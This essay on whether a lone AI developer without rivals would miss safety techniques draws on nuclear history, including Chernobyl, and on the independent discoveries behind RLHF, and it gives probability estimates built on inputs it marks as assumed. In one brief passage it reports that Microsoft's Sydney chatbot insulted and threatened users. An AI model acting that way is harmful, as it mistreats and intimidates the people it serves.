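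Both design laboratories also learned to use explosives that are very hard to set off by accident. These explosives release less energy for their weight, and the Navy wanted a lighter warhead for its missiles, so its new W88 went into service without them at the end of the 1980s. Forty years of competition had not made the Navy accept the safer option. As with AI policies, the obstacle was what the people in charge wanted, and another inventor would not have changed that.

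Livermore's first submarine warhead shows another risk. The laboratory could not test a safer core during the international pause in testing from 1958 to 1961, so it added a wire to block a nuclear explosion until someone armed the weapon. By the mid-1960s engineers had found that the wire corroded and could break, which might have made many of the warheads duds. Competition may have hurried the design, but the pause in testing explains the fault at least as well.

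### Soviet power reactors

The Soviet state designed, built, ran and regulated its own reactors, so its nuclear industry is the closest of these cases to a single developer with no domestic competitors. It is also the one that led to a disaster, at Chernobyl in April 1986. Years of investigation followed, so we can ask which safety knowledge the industry lacked and which it had but did not apply.

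Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, in which graphite keeps the reaction going and the cooling water mostly dampens it. Water dampens the reaction less when it boils into steam, so the reactor can speed up as it overheats, an effect called a positive void coefficient. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, a newly fuelled core did not have this weakness. On the night of the accident, the age of the fuel, the position of the control rods and the low power level had made the effect strong enough to outweigh all others on the reaction. The rods also had graphite sections near their ends, so an emergency shutdown that lowered fully raised rods into the core could start with a brief surge in its lower part.

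In August 1986 Soviet investigators told an international meeting in Vienna that only flagrant rule-breaking by the operators could have caused the Chernobyl accident. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted that account in their first report. After later studies, they revised it in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), usually called INSAG-7. INSAG-7 kept the general conclusions about the causes but gave much more weight to the reactor's design and to how the Soviet nuclear industry handled safety.

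Very little of the relevant knowledge was missing:

| Safety knowledge | Who had it before April 1986 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| A strong building around the reactor can hold in radioactive material | Engineers in the Soviet Union and abroad | Designers left it out of the RBMK |
| Boiling water can speed up the reaction | RBMK designers | They relied mainly on operating rules |
| Lowering the rods can cause a surge | Staff who tested a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania in 1983 | The designers told other plants, but the rods stayed as they were |
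| An RBMK can suffer fuel damage at low power | Investigators of a 1975 accident near Leningrad | Chernobyl's operators did not learn its causes |

Soviet engineers may have lacked a good calculation of how the boiling and the control rods would act together at low power. But within a few years of the Chernobyl accident they changed the fuel, added material that absorbs neutrons and modified the rods. They could hardly have done that so quickly if the remedies had needed new science.

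The Soviet Union did not export the RBMK but sold another reactor type, the WWER, abroad, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*. Finland bought two WWERs in the 1970s and insisted on a containment building and Western control equipment. The Soviet supplier could evidently build safer plants for a buyer that had other suppliers and its own regulator. Either of those could have made the difference, so the Finnish case is better evidence that outside pressure in general improves safety than that competition between suppliers does.

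Competing suppliers have failed in similar ways. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor's supplier was Babcock & Wilcox, which had three large American competitors. One of its engineers urged the company to send new instructions to all its customers. It had not done so by March 1979, when the same mistake destroyed much of the core of another of its reactors, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The American accident released far less radiation, partly because the reactor had a containment building, but Babcock & Wilcox, like the Soviet designers, had failed to pass on a warning.

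Chernobyl's former deputy chief engineer argued in Nuclear Engineering International that the INSAG-7 revision still relied on a mistaken assumption about the temperature of the cooling water. He went to prison after the accident and had a strong motive to blame the reactor. His objection concerns how the surge began, so it doesn't affect the evidence that people in the industry knew about the rods.

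### Why these cases are weak evidence

One case should change an estimate only a little. Suppose a monopoly that stifles invention would have a 30% chance of producing a record like Bell's, and one that does not would have a 60% chance. Someone who started out undecided should then be about 67% confident that monopoly does not stifle invention. But Bell's guaranteed income could have led to a good record in either case. If that income raises the two chances to 50% and 65%, the same person should be only about 57% confident.

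We are also more likely to hear about cases that ended very badly or very well. If three out of ten monopolies ignored a serious warning, and historians wrote about all three but only about one in five of the others, ignored warnings would make up 68% of the cases we can read about instead of 30%. Coverage of competitive industries is skewed in the same way, so comparing one famous disaster with another, such as Chernobyl with Three Mile Island, is less misleading than looking at monopolies alone. Bell Labs is famous because it invented so much, and historians rarely write about telephone monopolies that invented nothing.

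A closed programme can hide its failures for years, as the Soviet industry did with the 1975 accident. It can also hide successes, including techniques it found first but never published. The public history of weapons safety in particular may leave out both the best ideas and the worst mistakes.

The organisations' goals also differed from an AI developer's. Soviet ministries had production targets, the American government wanted better weapons than its enemy had, and Bell wanted reliable telephones at prices its regulators would accept. Each had reasons to neglect some kinds of safety and to work hard on others. An AI company selling to the public is probably closest to Bell, while a government project to build AI before a foreign rival would be closer to the weapons laboratories.

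In every case, several causes changed at once. The First World War disrupted laboratories as well as journals, and Soviet mathematicians lived under a dictatorship as well as being cut off from foreign colleagues. None of these communities lost an outside rival while everything else stayed the same, which is the comparison needed to answer the question.

| Case | What people missed, delayed or did not use | Other explanations | What the case can support |
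|---|---|---|---|
| Science in the First World War | Recent enemy research; dependent fields published less | Wartime disruption | Losing access to others' work changes topics and lowers output |
| Soviet and American mathematics | Whole areas of work, though not NP-completeness | Dictatorship, chance founders, fixed numbers of jobs | Isolated groups can miss ideas for decades, while prominent problems are more likely to have two finders |
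| Bell System | Baran's network; other companies' uses of Bell's patents | Regulated income, strong outside science | A monopoly can invent a lot and still hold back other people's ideas |
| Los Alamos and Livermore | The safer explosive in the W88 | One government customer, a pause in testing | One sponsor can run rival teams, and independent checking matters most when nobody can test |
| Soviet reactors | Known hazards of the RBMK | Secrecy, production targets, a weak regulator | A lone organisation can have safety knowledge and not apply it, though companies with rivals do this too |

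## Two judgements worked through: RLHF and published safety policies

The historical cases should change an estimate only a little, so a judgement about one technique rests mostly on that technique's own record. RLHF and frontier safety policies are useful to compare because somebody had to get RLHF to work, while a company only had to decide to publish a policy.

### Combining the evidence

Evaluators begin with the yearly chance that somebody finds the technique. The starting ranges were 1–5% for an obscure technique, 5–15% for an important but costly one, and 15–40% for one that many groups want and that improves a product. Evaluators should convert the chance into a rate, using −ln(1 − yearly chance), because they can add and subtract rates but not yearly chances. A 40% chance becomes a rate of 0.51.

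They then leave out any stage that outsiders had already completed when the rivals drop out, and raise the outsiders' rate if an independent inventor worked at a university or nonprofit.

Companies that may have copied the technique count only as evidence about u, the chance that a developer uses a technique it has read about.

Next, evaluators subtract the rivals' share of the rate and ask whether the remainder is plausible for this particular developer, given what it worked on. If f is the remaining rate (the developer's own plus the outsiders') and T is the number of years until the end date, the results are:

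chance that the technique is missing = exp(−f × T)

chance that it is found but not used = (1 − chance missing) × (1 − u)

average lateness = chance missing / f

The average lateness is the time between the end date and the discovery, and it counts as zero whenever the technique arrives in time.

Evaluators who are unsure of f should calculate the chance of a miss for several values of f and average those chances. Averaging the values of f first makes a miss look less likely than it is. If f is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7, the chance that the technique is missing after two and a half years is 48%, but using the average value of 0.4 gives 37%.

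### Where RLHF came from

RLHF is useful for safety because it lets a company train a model towards a goal that nobody can write down, as long as people can judge the model's outputs. Researchers had been working on this approach for well over a decade before any AI company did.

Around 2000 a program called Cobot took part in an online text-based world and learned from the rewards and punishments its users gave it. It was the first software agent to do so, according to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In 2008 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas introduced TAMER, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as one of the first methods close to modern RLHF. In TAMER, a person scores an agent's actions, the system learns to predict the scores, and the agent chooses actions it expects to score well. A later method, COACH,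 instead interprets feedback as a sign of how much better or worse an action was than the agent's usual behaviour.

People find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to score each one, but comparisons are harder for a program to learn from. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) therefore counts learning from comparisons as a milestone. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), more than one group introduced it independently. Riad Akrour and colleagues in France and Weiwei Cheng and colleagues in Germany both published work on it in 2011. This makes it a multiple discovery, and neither group worked for an AI company.

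In June 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind combined learning from human comparisons with deep neural networks. People watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better one, a network learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on the predictions. The method worked on Atari games and simulated robots. Christiano told TIME that others, especially in robotics, had already worked on learning values from humans, normally in much simpler settings.

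| Stage | Date | Who | Still there without OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from ratings | 2008 | University of Texas | Yes |
| Learning from comparisons | 2011 | Groups in France and Germany | Yes |
| Comparisons with deep networks | June 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | No |
| Ratings with deep networks | 2018 | US Army laboratory and University of Texas | Yes |
| Language models | 2019 | OpenAI | No |
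| Models sold to customers | January 2022 | OpenAI, with InstructGPT | No |
| Chatbot assistants | April and September 2022 | Anthropic, then DeepMind | No |

According to the 2023 survey, the name RLHF came only later, from papers published in 2021 and 2022. A search for the name would therefore miss the 2017 paper and every outside inventor.

OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic don't count as three independent finders of RLHF because they shared researchers. DeepMind staff co-wrote the 2017 paper, including Jan Leike, who worked on RLHF and related methods there for four years before joining OpenAI in early 2021 (Filan 2023, introduction to *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). Geoffrey Irving, who started an OpenAI team that fine-tuned language models in 2018, later moved to DeepMind. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, went on to co-found Anthropic. The dates in 2022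 show how quickly connected companies put a shared method to use, but they don't show how quickly a company without those people would have found it.

Outsiders had the idea and showed it working on small systems, but not on large language models. A single developer could have missed the step to large language models.

### The dispute between Christiano and Habryka

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano defended his RLHF work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Some people in AI safety thought RLHF had made AI more profitable and so sped up a dangerous race. Christiano replied, among other things, that others would have done the work anyway.

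Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought most of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF, and RLHF was not bound to happen. By his count, a year and a half passed between OpenAI's GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and in that time no other capabilities-focused laboratory set up its own RLHF pipeline apart from Anthropic, which he left out because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

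His dates are wrong. OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 in June 2020 and released ChatGPT two and a half years later, on 30 November 2022. A Reuters story quoted in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* also says ChatGPT launched two months before January 2023. A year and a half is closer to the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, which already used RLHF.

The correction helps his argument, since the other laboratories had a year longer to act than he thought. If three laboratories had no link to OpenAI (an assumed number) and each had a 25% chance per year of building a pipeline, there was a 12% chance that none would do so in two and a half years. If each had a 10% chance per year, that figure is 45%. Their inaction therefore favours the 10% rate over the 25% rate by about four to one, compared with only about two to one over a year and a half.

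He also overlooked DeepMind, which had published its Sparrow chatbot four months earlier. But his reason for excluding Anthropic applies almost as well to DeepMind, because of similar staff ties. He was right to ask for RLHF teams at organisations that Christiano's circle had not helped to build.

A bigger problem is that his evidence shows something about u, the chance that a developer uses a known technique, but very little about whether it would have found the technique unaided. OpenAI had published its method in 2017 and its first results on language models in 2019, so any laboratory that lacked a pipeline in 2022 had not used a technique it could read about. Companies may also train their models in ways they don't announce.

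Christiano wrote that RLHF was "definitely going to be done sooner or later", and that his team had started on it before it mattered commercially. He thought that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, who already specialised in reinforcement learning, would have done RLHF or something equally good without him. The page for the podcast episode *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* also credits Schulman with leading ChatGPT's creation. Habryka was unconvinced because he believed that Schulman cared about safety too and would have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it sped up commercialisation. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman mainly wanted to make useful things.

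For the single-developer question, Schulman's motives matter less than his employer. He co-founded OpenAI, so he could have replaced Christiano only in a world where OpenAI survives. Christiano and Habryka were arguing about whether OpenAI needed its safety researchers, which is a different question from what would happen if only one company existed.

### Whether something else would have done

Christiano also argued that if nobody had adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well. OpenAI's models allow a rough test. The company trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with full RLHF. Christiano thought the difference between them was modest. Some commenters agreed and saw a larger improvement from GPT-3 to text-davinci-002. Another had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive at dialogue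 and ChatGPT much better. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 may also have had different training data, so comparing them may not isolate the effect of RLHF.

In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, insulted and threatened users. Habryka took it as an example of what a company gets without RLHF, and called it "economically unviable". But he was relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Someone else in the thread pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in ways that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, both trained without full RLHF, did not. On that reading, Microsoft had done a poor job with the cruder method.

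The judgement depends heavily on how broadly evaluators describe RLHF. Training a model on its own best-rated outputs also uses people's judgements to steer it towards a goal that nobody has written down. If that is the feature that matters for safety, text-davinci-002, which was trained this way, has it. The model lacks only RLHF's particular way of learning from those judgements, and Sydney is at best weak evidence that this part was necessary.

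### RLHF in numbers

In the calculation below, every frontier developer except one drops out in June 2017, just before the paper appeared. The remaining developer is one that had no part in the paper, such as Meta. The calculation ends on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The technique counts as found once somebody shows it working on a large language model. The calculation also assumes that models improve on the same schedule as in reality.

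The yearly chance should differ between the two halves of this period. Christiano says that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on costly human judgements was impractical. His own first attempt with a language model, in mid-2017, did not look promising enough to scale up. So 7% a year, near the bottom of the middle range, is a reasonable starting estimate for June 2017 to June 2020. Once GPT-3 showed what large language models could do, a method for making them follow instructions had obvious commercial value, so 40% a year is reasonable for the second half.

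The calculation then has to subtract the rivals' share. Companies wrote 37% of the safety papers in Strauss and colleagues' comparison, but that includes the survivor's papers, so it reduces each figure by 30%. This lowers 7% to about 5% and 40% to about 30%. The reduction is probably too small, because few universities could train large language models.

Neither Christiano nor Habryka gave yearly chances. The outer columns are a translation of their arguments into numbers, and every input is assumed.

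| | Christiano's view | In between | Habryka's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance, June 2017 to June 2020 (assumed) | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| Yearly chance, June 2020 to November 2022 (assumed) | 60% | 30% | 15% |
| Chance that the developer uses it once found, u (assumed) | 95% | 85% | 70% |
| Missing when ChatGPT came out | 7% | 35% | 61% |
| Found but not used | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| Developer lacks it for either reason | 12% | 45% | 73% |
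| Average lateness | 1 month | 12 months | 45 months |

If the three columns are equally believable, the chance of a miss is 34%, almost the same as in the middle column. But the average lateness is 19 months, well above the middle column's 12, because the long delay in the slow case raises it.

The yearly chance after June 2020 has the largest effect on the chance of a miss. Raising it from 15% to 60%, with the other inputs kept at their middle-column values, lowers the chance of a miss from 57% to 9%. Raising the earlier yearly chance from 3% to 10% lowers the chance of a miss only from 37% to 30%. Raising u from 70% to 95% doesn't change the chance of a miss, but it lowers the chance that the developer lacks the technique for either reason from 55% to 38%.

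Most of that later rate must come from the developer. The middle column's 30% a year corresponds to a rate of 0.36, of which outsiders might contribute 0.08 and the developer 0.28 (both assumed). With a rate of 0.10, as in the earlier invented example, the developer would have a 55% chance of a miss. Evidence about what the surviving company was doing with language models around 2020 is therefore more useful than another forerunner from robotics.

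None of this applies if OpenAI is the surviving developer. Christiano was already planning the project when he joined, and he had considered using simulated feedback instead of human judges until his manager, Amodei, persuaded him not to. DeepMind falls somewhere between OpenAI and a company like Meta, because it had Leike and other co-authors of the paper but would have lacked Christiano and Irving. The choice of survivor changes the result at least as much as the whole disagreement about Schulman does.

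If there is a 50% chance that a cruder way of training on human judgements would have been good enough, the middle column's 35% falls to about 18%. A developer without competitors might also have waited four years after reaching GPT-3's level before selling a chatbot to the public, which on its own would lower the chance of a miss at launch to 21%.

### Why a company without rivals might publish a safety policy

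Frontier safety policies very likely pass the discovery stage. The idea came from a nonprofit, ARC Evals, which was promoting it to companies in 2023. Interviewing Christiano that year, Patel mentioned that Christiano's organisation was working with the large laboratories to identify when models would be too unsafe to keep scaling. If the rivals vanish a month before Anthropic publishes its policy, the single developer has heard the idea or soon will. If they vanish several years earlier, ARC Evals might have no companies to advise, but someone would probably borrow the idea from other dangerous industries.

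So nearly everything depends on whether the developer would have a reason to publish.

A single developer would lose several reasons to publish a safety policy. With no competitors, it has nobody to set an example for and nobody to look more responsible than. Publishing also has a drawback that doesn't depend on rivals, because outsiders can then catch the company breaking its promises. If Anthropic's pledge to pause hadn't been public, critics couldn't have complained when the company dropped it.

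A single developer would still have some reasons to publish a safety policy. A company that fears regulation may publish one to persuade a government that no law is needed, or to influence the law that comes. Its staff may ask for one. Managers may want fixed thresholds to settle internal arguments, although a private document would do that just as well. A promise to pause would also be easier to make, because no competitor could take the market during the pause.

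Christiano, whose organisation produced the idea, told TIME that outside pressure on laboratories to adopt responsible policies would be important. He also thought OpenAI and Anthropic were probably the two companies most interested in having outsiders evaluate their models. If the single developer were a less interested company, it would be less likely to publish a safety policy.

### Safety policies in numbers

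The best evidence on voluntary publication comes from the eight months between Anthropic's policy and the Seoul announcement, before governments had set a deadline. Of the eight other developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, OpenAI published after three months and Google DeepMind after eight. The eight companies spent a combined 59 months (4.9 years) without a policy, so the rate was about 0.4 publications per company per year. If Google DeepMind was already preparing for the summit, leaving out its policy as not voluntary lowers the rate to 0.2.

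Those companies could see Anthropic's example and had competitors to consider, so a lone developer's rate should be lower. Nobody has measured how much lower. The columns below use three quarters of the 0.4 rate, half of an intermediate rate of 0.3, and a quarter of the 0.2 rate. The calculation covers three years from September 2023.

| | Rivalry mattered little | In between | Rivalry mattered a lot |
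|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of voluntary publication per year (assumed) | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Chance that nobody has had the idea (assumed) | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Idea available, no policy published | 40% | 61% | 77% |
| No policy for either reason | 42% | 66% | 87% |
| No policy, if a government asks for one | 20% | 31% | 41% |
| No policy, if a law requires one | 2% | 3% | 4% |

The row for a government request uses the record of the Seoul commitments. Seventeen of the twenty signatories had no framework when the governments announced the commitments, and nine of those seventeen (53%) later published one. The row for a law assumes 95% compliance. A request or a law also supplies the idea, so it helps even in the few cases where nobody had thought of it.

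The law affects the result far more than the number of independent inventors does. In the middle column, it lowers the chance of having no policy from 66% to 3%. Raising the voluntary rate from 0.05 to 0.30 lowers that chance from 87% to 44%. Cutting the chance that the idea was missing from 10% to 2% lowers it only from 67% to 64%, so finding three more independent inventors of the safety policy would not noticeably change the result.

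The result with a law assumes that lawmakers would have passed one even without several companies' published policies to build on. If the chance of such a law is only 50%, the middle column's 3% becomes 34%.

A law also limits the delay. Without one, the single developer would take an average of 3.3, 6.7 or 20 years to publish, depending on the column, and the 20-year figure mostly means that it probably wouldn't publish. California's law took effect about 28 months after Anthropic published. If an equivalent law had taken effect on the same date and the developer had obeyed it, the average delay would be between 1.7 and 2.2 years in all three columns.

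The table counts only whether a policy exists, and the frameworks that companies published for the Seoul deadline were often thin.

### Errors in the judge and the witnesses

Hindsight makes a technique that worked look easier to find than it was. In 2023 Christiano described RLHF to TIME as an early and natural step, but he has also said that most of the researchers he talked to before 2017 thought the basic strategy impractical. Both statements may be true, since a step can seem natural to someone thinking about alignment and pointless to everyone else. An evaluator who remembers only the first statement will choose too high a rate. If hindsight leads the evaluator to double the yearly chance after June 2020 from 15% to 30%, the estimated chance of a miss falls from 57% to 35%.

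Memories of old arguments have the same weakness. Habryka recalled that before ChatGPT, people said RLHF would probably not happen without their work, and he thought Christiano had doubted that it would matter much commercially. He admitted he might be misremembering. Christiano replied that he had never thought RLHF would go undone. A comment or grant application written in 2019 would be better evidence than either man's recollection in 2023.

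Evaluators also study only techniques that somebody has found. Suppose half of all useful techniques are easy, with a real-world discovery rate of 0.6 a year, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.1. After two years the world has found 70% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones, so about 79% of the known techniques are easy. Estimates based on RLHF and other famous successes will therefore overstate how well a lone developer would do across all techniques, including undiscovered ones. A smaller bias favours rivalry, because its defenders naturally choose examples that rival companies produced.

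In the dispute over RLHF, Christiano had an incentive to say that others would have built it anyway, because critics were blaming him for its consequences. Inventors usually have the opposite incentive. Another commenter pointed out that this claim also reduced his credit, since if RLHF was bound to happen, so were the benefits he claimed. Christiano replied that doing something sooner still matters. Habryka had spent two years warning people that RLHF would help companies sell AI, so ChatGPT's success suited his case.

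Suppose there was a 90% chance that Christiano would say RLHF was inevitable if it was, and a 60% chance that he would say so if it wasn't (both figures are assumed). Someone who started out undecided should then be only 60% confident that it was inevitable. His admissions deserve more weight than this claim. He conceded that much of the follow-up work had not worked well on models of GPT-3's size, so researchers could have waited until others did RLHF anyway and spent the time on something else. He found this the most compelling argument against his own impact, and he had little to gain by mentioning it.

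Interviewers make a simpler error when they credit one person. Patel presented Christiano as having led the invention of RLHF. That is fair for the version OpenAI used, but a reader who stops there won't look for the groups in France and Germany.

The evaluator's existing views also affect the estimate. Christiano thought that he and Habryka had a persistent disagreement, in which he gave more weight to fundamentals and Habryka saw events as more contingent. That disagreement would have affected the yearly chances they assigned to any technique. An evaluator who already favours or opposes a single AI project should write down the inputs before running the calculation, then ask someone who disagrees to supply another set.
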